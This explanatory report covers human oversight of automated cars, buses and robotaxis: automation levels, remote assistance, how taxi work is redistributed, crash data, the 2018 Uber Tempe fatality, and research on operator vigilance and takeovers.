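# Human oversight and exception handling in automated passenger transport

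## What automated vehicles do and which jobs are left for people

Automated passenger transport means cars, buses and trains that drive themselves for some or all of a trip. In a car or bus, the automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates within set conditions, without a person watching the road. Driverless metro lines have run since the early 1980s. Robotaxis, taxis with nobody at the wheel, are much newer and are spreading fast. All of these services still employ people to supervise vehicles, take over from them, respond to requests from vehicles in a control room, and look after passengers. Much of that work concerns exceptions, which are situations that the ADS cannot resolve alone or resolves wrongly.

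A single robotaxi trip can involve many of these people. Suppose a passenger in San Francisco orders a car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Somebody has already cleaned the car, and a depot technician has maintained it. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contract worker at Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces, and worse, on back seats. Burleigh (2026), in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, reported that co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana says the company will still need people to change tyres and calibrate sensors. Some depot work is new to the taxi trade. *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) mentions software start-up procedures and regular downloads of the data a car has collected.

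Once the trip starts, a passenger with a question can call a rider support worker. If the car meets something ambiguous, the ADS sends a request to a remote assistance agent in a control centre, who looks at the scene and sends back information or advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 such agents were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026. That number includes an Event Response Team of senior agents, who handle the office side of emergencies. After a collision, they talk to the police and the passenger, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. Waymo described these duties when US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Tesla, Zoox and Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, also have published replies. Field crews drive out to cars with problems such as a flat tyre or a crumpled door. Many crew members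 used to be safety operators, the trained people who sit in an automated vehicle during testing and can take control at once.

### Who watches the road, and who acts when something fails

The number of these people a service needs depends a good deal on what its vehicles can do when something goes wrong. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Questions about human oversight arise at levels 2, 3 and 4, and two further terms help distinguish them.

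The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed an automated driving system (ADS). It can shrink as well as grow. In November 2026 Waymo took freeways out of its driverless service across the United States, after its cars had driven into closed lanes and construction zones.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue the trip. During a hailstorm over Beijing in September 2025, robotaxis of the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over by themselves. Yu Fei, one of the company's remote assistance workers, still had to spend several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and phoning the passengers inside, according to KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

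At **Level 2**, the vehicle can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. According to SAE's chart, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), this is true even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, because they must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety requires it. They may get no warning. *Driving Automation Definitions* counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

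At **Level 3**, an ADS does all the driving inside its operational design domain. The person may stop watching the road but must remain ready for a takeover request, the vehicle's signal to resume driving within a set time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system that drives in slow, dense traffic on a divided highway and alerts the driver when the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the person must also notice a failure in the vehicle itself and decide whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition.

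At **Level 4**, the ADS also has to handle the fallback. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that this is mainly how Level 4 differs from Level 3. A Level 3 system hands a problem to the driver with some notice, while a Level 4 system has to handle it without a driver when operating within its intended conditions. Robotaxis with an empty front seat are Level 4.

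An automation level describes a system's design, and the service's operator may still choose to put someone on board. When Kaplan and colleagues took 11 rides in a public Level 4 service in the summer of 2022, two of the cars had a safety operator. So a vehicle with someone in the driver's seat isn't necessarily at Level 2, and people may still be helping a vehicle whose driver's seat is empty.

### Advice and remote control

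That help can take two forms, and SAE added a term for each in its 2021 revision. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, a person who is not in the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates it directly.

Waymo's reply to the senator describes a case of remote assistance. A car needed a way round an obstruction, and an agent, who had no steering or brake controls, suggested a path. The ADS detected a cyclist about to enter that path, so the car waited. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the ADS carried out the manoeuvre.

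According to Tesla's reply, its agents can go further and, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. This is meant to get a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services.

The line between advising a car and driving it remotely is not always clear. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. This could count as either very detailed advice or very restricted driving. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

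The distinction matters most for collisions. A video delay is immediately dangerous when a person is steering remotely, whereas an ADS that is still driving can brake for cyclists whatever the remote agent does. Bad advice from the agent can still lead to a bad manoeuvre, though, and Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes on automated vehicle safety, thinks the division between "assistant" and "driver" is too crude. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* proposes six roles, which people can fill on site or remotely: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer, the last of which rarely comes up in arguments about who is driving. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* summarises an industry consortium's classification that also goes beyond driving and assistance. It covers monitoring and dispatching vehicles, and remote contact with customers, authorities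 such as the police, and other road users.

### Where a taxi driver's work goes

In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) of George Washington University give the most systematic account of how automation reshuffles the work of a taxi service. They drew on government occupational data, direct observation, semi-structured interviews and archival documents. Earlier studies covered only part of the work, usually the driving. Kaplan and colleagues treated all the roles and tasks in a taxi service as a single system, and found that introducing AI rearranges tasks throughout it.

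Automation rearranges human work in three ways. *Distributing* splits one driver's tasks among several roles. *Consolidating* combines tasks into a new role. *Scaffolding* adds new support tasks that the automation needs.

The team's 2023 conference paper makes these easier to picture. For that paper the researchers interviewed 13 experts, who between them covered the operations of six automated vehicle companies, and compared the results with two detailed ethnographies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. They then listed the functions of a taxi service and noted who performs each one:

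| Task | Ordinary taxi | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Cleaning and refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering passengers' questions | Driver | Remote "tele-assistant" and app |
| Dealing with a crash | Driver | Field support agent |
| Collecting the fare | Driver | App |
| Monitoring and assisting the vehicle from a distance | Nobody | Remote "tele-assistant" |
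| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, with sensors added |

The middle column shows a clear case of distributing, because one job has become several and software now does some of the work. The tele-assistant's job looks like consolidating, since the same person might reassure a passenger, answer a firefighter's call and help the car past an obstacle. Remote assistance has no counterpart in an ordinary taxi and seems to be scaffolding, as does the extra work on sensors.

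At Waymo, the broad tele-assistant role already seems to be splitting up again. Its agents now hold separate certifications for different kinds of request, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path, and emergencies go to the Event Response Team. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, likewise lists remote assistance and rider support as separate elements in the design of an operations centre. This is roughly what one would expect as fleets grow, because a company with a few dozen cars can hardly employ a specialist for every kind of problem.

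The research does not settle how many jobs will remain. In 2023, Kaplan and colleagues declined to predict the number of driving jobs lost or created. They thought remote assistance was unlikely to disappear completely, because unusual situations keep arising on the road, although each assistant might come to serve more vehicles. They also doubted that technology could easily replace the help drivers give disabled passengers, and raised the possibility of keeping an attendant on board who would look after passengers and handle faults but not normally drive.

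### How large the services are

In late 2026 Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Two safety recalls in November each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). In February it had 3,000 vehicles and provided 400,000 rides a week. It reportedly wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

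California's regulator publishes more detailed numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September, about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. This matters for human oversight because on those miles nobody is inside to press a help button or report odd behavior by the car.

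Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. The cars had company staff in them at first, but by August 2026 the fleet appeared to be operating without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Amazon-owned Zoox carries people in robotaxis under a federal demonstration exemption, the first that the US road safety regulator gave to a domestic manufacturer. Zoox's remote staff, called tacticians, give the vehicles guidance but cannot drive them.

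In China, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai all run robotaxis with no safety operator on board. London is at an earlier stage. Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* reports that Uber started a service there on 3 September 2026 with 15 cars, which have safety drivers inside and use technology from the British company Wayve.

Buses and shuttles form a smaller and more mixed group. May Mobility, a Michigan company that works with transit authorities, says it has more than 20 deployments. Its remote agents can suggest or approve a driving choice but cannot drive the vehicle. For larger transit buses, the National Academies consider an option in which the operator's job would change, but the operator would stay on board and remain the first person to respond to an incident. Field supervisors would mostly check that vehicles perform properly and keep to their routes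 and schedules, and would help with incidents that need someone on the spot.

### What the crash record shows about people

Waymo's safety record is strong. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the benchmark. That is roughly 180 crashes, where average human drivers would have had a little over 1,000.

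Waymo did the calculation itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and anyone can download the data and repeat the work. Its benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison applies to city streets.

No safety operator sat in the cars on any of those miles, so the record is fairly good evidence that a fleet can have few injury crashes with nobody on board watching the road. It is much weaker evidence of how much the people in control rooms and depots contribute to safety, because they supported the fleet throughout and there is no comparison fleet that drove without them.

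Separating the remote agents' contribution from that of the ADS requires knowing at least how often the agents step in. All seven companies refused to give that figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says that its agents play no part in avoiding collisions in real time, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. If so, the ADS probably accounts for most of the reduction in crashes. This is easy to believe for emergency braking, but less obvious for slower choices, such as which way to go around an obstacle, that put a car in a safe or unsafe place to begin with.

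Injury figures also leave out a lot of what goes wrong, so a low crash rate does not show that people have little work to do or that they always do it well. The senator's office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent had supplied incorrect information. Such an error does not count as an injury crash if nobody is hurt. Injury figures also exclude 11 incidents in October and November 2026 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes without a collision.

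The table below shows the jobs at each level of automation. The Level 2 and 3 columns are for an ordinary private car, and the Level 4 columns are for a robotaxi.

| Job | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4, safety operator on board | Level 4, no staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Driver, constantly | ADS | ADS and safety operator | ADS |
| Acting when something fails | Driver, at once | Driver, after a takeover request or on noticing a fault | ADS, unless the safety operator steps in first | ADS, by reaching a minimal risk condition |
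| Advising the vehicle in an exception | Nobody; the driver handles it | Nobody; the driver takes over | Remote assistance agent, or the safety operator takes over | Remote assistance agent |
| Moving a stuck vehicle | Driver | Driver | Safety operator | Field crew, or a remote driver at some companies |
| Dealing with police after a crash | Driver | Driver | Safety operator and emergency response staff | Emergency response staff and field crew |
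| Helping passengers | Driver | Driver | Safety operator and rider support | Rider support, or an attendant where there is one |
| Cleaning, charging and repairs | Owner and mechanic | Owner and mechanic | Cleaner and depot technician | Cleaner and depot technician |

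## Watching the road while the vehicle drives

A safety operator must be ready to take over at any second, even though the automated driving system (ADS) does nearly all the driving. Companies use safety operators while a system is still too unreliable to run alone, and some, like Uber in London, keep them on board when they start carrying the public. Safety depends on the operator paying attention, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

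### What the operator does

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the operators' job in unusual detail. The operators worked for Uber, which was then testing its own automated driving system (ADS) in Arizona.

Before a trip, the operators inspected the car, its sensors and its cameras. On the test route, they pulled up a red knob and pressed a button to start the ADS. They then had to watch the road and the ADS's behaviour, with their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. They could take control immediately by steering, braking or accelerating. After a takeover, two icons appeared on a tablet for ten seconds, and the operator pressed one to record whether the situation had been hazardous or the ADS had merely behaved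 oddly. They also used the tablet to log unusual events outside the car, such as a stopped school bus.

Much of the skill is in predicting what the vehicle will do next. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed the six bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire. The minibus braked harshly near an old power station entrance, so one driver often took over just before that point. It also ran close to the kerb, and another driver learned to watch the gap in the mirror instead of grabbing the wheel too soon. A third let the bus drift a little but took control once it started to cross the white line. If it came out of a junction on the wrong side of the road, this driver let it correct itself when the road was empty and took over when there was traffic.

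Company policy partly determines how soon operators step in. The minibus drivers' instructions were "if in doubt, take back control". Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the ADS had misclassified something. The cautious rule means losing some test data, since engineers never learn what the vehicle would have done. Uber's rule gives the operator less time. Stepping in also carries some risk. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator hit a parked car after steering away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane.

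### Why attention fades

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, measured it for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, when radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter over the rest of the two-hour session.

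Later work found that the decline can start sooner. *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019), a research review carried out before the Oxfordshire trial, cites studies in which vigilance fell within the first 15 minutes, and sometimes within five, on tasks such as air traffic control and long-distance driving. Psychologists disagree about whether this happens because the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention or because sustained watching is demanding and wears people out. The review cites behavioural and neural evidence for the second view. If the second view is right, rest would help operators more than something to relieve the boredom.

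Calvert and colleagues also describe an experiment that separated active fatigue, which comes from constantly adjusting the controls, from passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring a system that needs little or no input. Only passive fatigue made people worse at braking or steering in an emergency. Drivers of ordinary buses in heavy traffic probably suffer more from active fatigue, so long experience of driving tired may not prepare them well to supervise a bus that drives itself.

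In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, explained why better technology doesn't remove the problem. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's two main duties are then monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People monitor badly for the reasons Mackworth found. They also take over badly, because they get little practice and must take control in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators learn least from the daily work.

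A safety operator may work for months or years without needing to prevent a crash. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 mph over an eight-hour shift, covering 160 miles. If it needs one intervention to prevent a crash every 10,000 miles, the operator will make one in about 62 shifts, or roughly three months of full-time work. In the same number of hours, Mackworth's watchers would have seen around 12,000 double jumps. If the system improves to one necessary intervention per 100,000 miles, the operator will make one in 625 shifts, or about two and a half years, and many operators will leave the job before making one.

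The same events are common for the company. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving one such shift a day, covers 16,000 miles a day and needs 1.6 interventions a day at the first rate. At the second rate it still needs one nearly every week, and the operator who intervenes has probably never had to do so before.

Imperfect supervision is still useful, because an operator who catches most failures prevents most of the crashes they would cause. But operators relax as the ADS improves, which cancels some of the benefit. In an invented example, an ADS needs intervention every 10,000 miles and its operator misses one in ten of those interventions, so a failure goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the ADS ten times better, but the operator, seeing so few failures, starts to miss half of them. A failure now goes uncorrected every 200,000 miles, so the vehicle is only twice as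 safe. If the operator stopped paying attention altogether, a failure would go uncorrected every 100,000 miles, the same rate as before the improvement.

In practice, operators take over even when they don't have to, whether for roadworks, for comfort or because they are nervous, so they are busier than the arithmetic implies. But these takeovers also become rarer as a system matures.

### The crash in Tempe

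On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS had been driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and there was no crosswalk where the woman crossed. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

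| Seconds before impact | What the ADS registered | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing yet | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, by turns | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
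| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path; emergency | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Collision still imminent; alert sounded | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | ADS disengaged by the steering input | Began to steer left, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to work out where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking steadily towards the car's path.

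By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the ADS to use. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the ADS held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator that the pause had started. If a crash was still unavoidable after the pause, the ADS would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact. Uber therefore relied most heavily on the operator in emergencies where the ADS's own response was most limited.

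The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She spent 34% of the car's 31.5 minutes of movement on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the lap before the crash and along the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before impact, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

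The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The car was leaving a bend when its sensors first detected the woman, and even a careful driver might not have looked towards her then. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, she would have been in a driver's normal field of view. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react.

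Uber had removed two protections that might have made up for the operator's inattention. One was the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the car could not choose between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system working, using 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

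The other protection was a second employee in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which let it run more test cars. A new tablet made logging simpler, but the operator now had to look away from the road to do it, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the operator used a phone.

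Uber's car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the footage, and the company usually checked it only after someone reported a possible infraction. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule through these checks between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The real number of offenders was presumably higher, since Uber checked so rarely. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

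NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less well when it seldom fails. That is plausible, but the crash is an awkward example of the vigilance decrement, because Mackworth's watchers were trying to pay attention and couldn't keep it up, whereas this operator had set up a phone before she left the garage. Tempe best demonstrates how a company can rely mainly on one person's attention to prevent a crash, yet rarely check that the person is watching the road.

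### What private drivers do at Level 2

Researchers have measured attention more closely in private cars than in test fleets. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, much as a safety operator does. Private drivers have no special training and no supervisor, so they are probably less attentive than professionals. But the studies use cameras and vehicle data, which are more reliable than drivers' own accounts of their attention.

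The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published two studies of this kind in 2024, in which drivers borrowed cars for a month. In one, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car warned them to pay attention 3,858 times, roughly once every three miles. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, but over time they also learned how the warnings worked and fitted other activities around them. In the other study, 29 people drove a Volvo with a similar system and did more things unrelated to driving when it was on than when they drove unaided.

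Drivers seem to disengage much more once they are used to automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent 20 volunteers cars, some of which had Volvo's Level 2 system. After a month, drivers using that system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The sample was small, so these figures are rough, but the direction is what one would expect from drivers who have watched a system work well for weeks.

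Keeping drivers' eyes on the road may not be enough to prevent crashes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used a car whose automation worked almost perfectly but needed supervision. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers in the relevant comparison (28%) crashed while looking at the object they hit. Telling drivers about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent the crashes. Apparently, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

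This failure differs from the one in Tempe and is harder to detect. A camera can show that someone is looking at a phone, but not that someone looking at a stationary car wrongly assumes the automation will brake.

### Choosing, training and rostering bus operators

The Oxfordshire trial, MultiCAV, gives more encouraging evidence of what professionals can do. First Bus ran the minibus on public services for 12 weeks in 2023. The first route was a 12-minute circuit of a business park at up to 20 mph. The second went to Didcot Parkway railway station and back, took about 40 minutes and included a stretch at 40 mph. Flower and colleagues report no safety incidents or near misses on either route.

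First Bus advertised the job at a depot and chose six of its own drivers, who had driven buses for between 4 and 16 years. It considered their driving experience, their collisions over the previous five years, complaints from the public and their attitude to the trial.

Their training took less than two full days. They started on an off-road track, spent a morning in a classroom, and then practised on the route. The trainer put the track first so that the theory would mean more to people who had already felt the bus drive itself. Nobody took a formal test, though each driver had to complete at least two laps in the driving seat. Uber's training had lasted at least three weeks, with written and driving tests and motorised dummies as pedestrians. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed it, so a longer course evidently does not guarantee attention later on.

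The drivers usually worked two long days a week on the minibus, from 7:00 to 18:30, with two half-hour breaks. They worked in pairs and took turns in the driving seat. The plan was to swap every two hours. They found the work intense at first and changed to one hour, but went back to two within four days. Most said they could manage longer, since they were used to four hours at a time on ordinary buses. By the second route, most felt confident enough to work without a colleague, provided that crews changed often and had enough rest, and the company let them choose.

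All six drivers said they could concentrate without difficulty and were never bored. This is surprising given decades of vigilance research, in which two hours is a very long time to watch for anything. The most likely explanation is that they had plenty to do. On the first route, three of the drivers reported taking over two to four times on each 12-minute lap, besides the places where they always had to drive by hand. They were therefore intervening every few minutes, far more often than once in 62 shifts. They were also volunteers doing something new that they were proud of, for only two days a week.

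Flower and colleagues did not measure how attentive the drivers were. They relied on interviews and acknowledge that they had no eye-tracking or reaction-time data to compare with what the drivers said. Their findings are good evidence that experienced bus drivers can learn the role quickly and will tolerate it, at least for a few weeks, but they don't show that the same drivers would stay alert for a year on a bus that almost never needed them.

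Trust changed quickly even in that short time. The drivers began by taking over "for every small reason", and one was frightened by how fast the bus accelerated. They intervened less as they gained experience and engineers improved the system. Some of that is learning, because constantly interrupting a capable system doesn't help. But it is hard for an observer, and perhaps even for the driver, to tell when well-founded trust has turned into complacency. One driver said that when the bus mounted a kerb at a roundabout, he did not take control immediately because it usually corrected itself.

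### Who supervises the operators

A lawsuit that became public in July 2026 accuses Tesla of overstretching both the safety operators who monitor its test cars and the manager who supervised them. Javier Medrano, who managed operators testing the company's Full Self-Driving software in Houston, says Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, his job included auditing driving clips, riding along with operators each week and managing safety incidents. He says a Tesla director had set a baseline of one manager for every 15 operators, but his team grew to 38.

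Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* adds that, according to the complaint, the cars ran around the clock and test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week. At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, one of the cars hit a member of the public. Medrano says he was so sleep-deprived that he took the emergency call "while physically asleep" and gave the operator unsafe guidance. He says she stayed at the scene for about an hour, where, according to Engadget, an allegedly impaired person approached her.

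These are one side's allegations, and Medrano is representing himself. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment, and Engadget had requested comment but not received it by publication. According to the complaint, the director who fired Medrano blamed him for failing to delegate. The coverage does not establish that a tired or inattentive operator caused the collision.

If the working hours are accurate, they matter more for road safety than the number of operators per manager. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Someone working 80 hours a week could hardly keep to a similar limit unless most of the work was outside the driver's seat.

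A good ratio of supervisors to operators doesn't achieve much by itself. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor, which is close to the baseline Medrano says Tesla set, but the supervisors rarely looked at the videos. A regulator or buyer would learn more by asking how many hours of footage someone reviews each week and what happens when they find a problem.

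### Which remedies work

The case for **cameras that track the operator's gaze** is strongest for plain distraction. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had fitted cameras that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Such a system would very probably have caught the Tempe operator on the previous lap, when she looked away for 26.5 seconds. She also looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last few minutes before the crash. The NTSB approved of the change but gave no figures for how much attention improved. The Tesla drivers' behavior shows that people respond to alerts but also learn to work around them. A gaze camera does not help with drivers who look straight at an obstacle and wait for the car to brake.

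**Two-person crews** are popular, but the evidence for them is limited. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person to handle logging and act as a back-up monitor, so the operator in the driver's seat no longer had to look at the tablet. This makes sense, and a colleague's presence would surely discourage the operator from watching television. But neither the Uber investigation nor the MultiCAV trial compared attention with one and two people on board. If two people each missed a fifth of hazards independently, both would miss only one in 25, but the real gain must be smaller because they chat, get tired at the same time and may each assume that the other is watching. The second person also has no steering wheel and can only warn the operator.

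**Shorter stints** have better experimental support. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared. No road service described here changes operators that often. The MultiCAV drivers preferred two-hour stints to one-hour ones, but people don't reliably judge how well they are concentrating. A company with two qualified operators on board could swap them every half hour at almost no extra cost, if the route has somewhere suitable to stop.

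**Simulated events** are meant to show operators rare hazards more often. Airport security uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) then found that most of the extra misses went away when people could correct a hasty answer, so part of the effect comes from pressing the wrong key out of habit. Nobody can safely insert a fake pedestrian into the windscreen view of a live road, but a company could run surprise events on a closed track every few weeks, or have the vehicle prompt the operator at random times to say what it is about to do. The luggage results make these measures worth trying, but do not show how much they would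 help on a road.

Mackworth found that telling watchers whether they had caught or missed each signal kept their detection rate from declining over time. Supervisors could give operators slower feedback by regularly reviewing video with them, covering near misses as well as rule-breaking. Calvert and colleagues recommend periods of manual driving, which keep the operator involved and slow the loss of driving skill.

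Of the remedies in the Tempe case, the car's ordinary emergency brakes had the largest measured effect. In Volvo's simulation, they prevented the collision in 85% of versions without any human response. Uber kept them enabled when it resumed testing, removed the one-second pause, and allowed the ADS to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gives an operator who looks up late more time to react.

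## Taking back control when the vehicle asks

Unlike a safety operator, a driver at Level 3 does not have to keep watching the road. Someone who has been reading or watching a film for 20 minutes may have only seconds to start driving well after a takeover request, which is a bigger worry here than the vigilance decrement. Most of the evidence comes from private motorists in simulators, but any bus or taxi company that let its drivers look away on easy stretches would face the same problem.

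### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver types on a phone. The car then requests a takeover, either for a planned reason, such as the end of the stretch where the ADS can operate, or for an unplanned one, such as fog or missing lane markings. It makes the request with a sound, a message on a screen or a vibration, and often all three. The driver looks up, puts the phone down, takes hold of the wheel and finds the pedals. The driver must also work out how fast the car is going, who is in the next lane and why the ADS is handing back control. Only then can the driver sensibly choose between braking, steering and carrying on. After the first action, the driver needs several more seconds to settle into steady control.

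The steps in taking back control overlap, and drivers can do them in a bad order, for example by grabbing the wheel before looking in the mirrors. They can also be unsure afterwards whether they or the car is driving. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) observed drivers on real roads in a car with several levels of automation and found that they confused its modes. Respondents to Kim's online survey also differed on which driving tasks they thought the car would keep doing after a driver intervened.

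Researchers usually measure **takeover time** from the request, or from the event that should prompt a response, to the driver's first real input. A common threshold for that input is turning the wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. **Takeover quality** is how well the person then drives, judged by how hard they brake, how far they stray from the lane and how close they come to a collision. A fast takeover can still be poor, and drivers with little time often brake or steer violently.

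### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in June 2022, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

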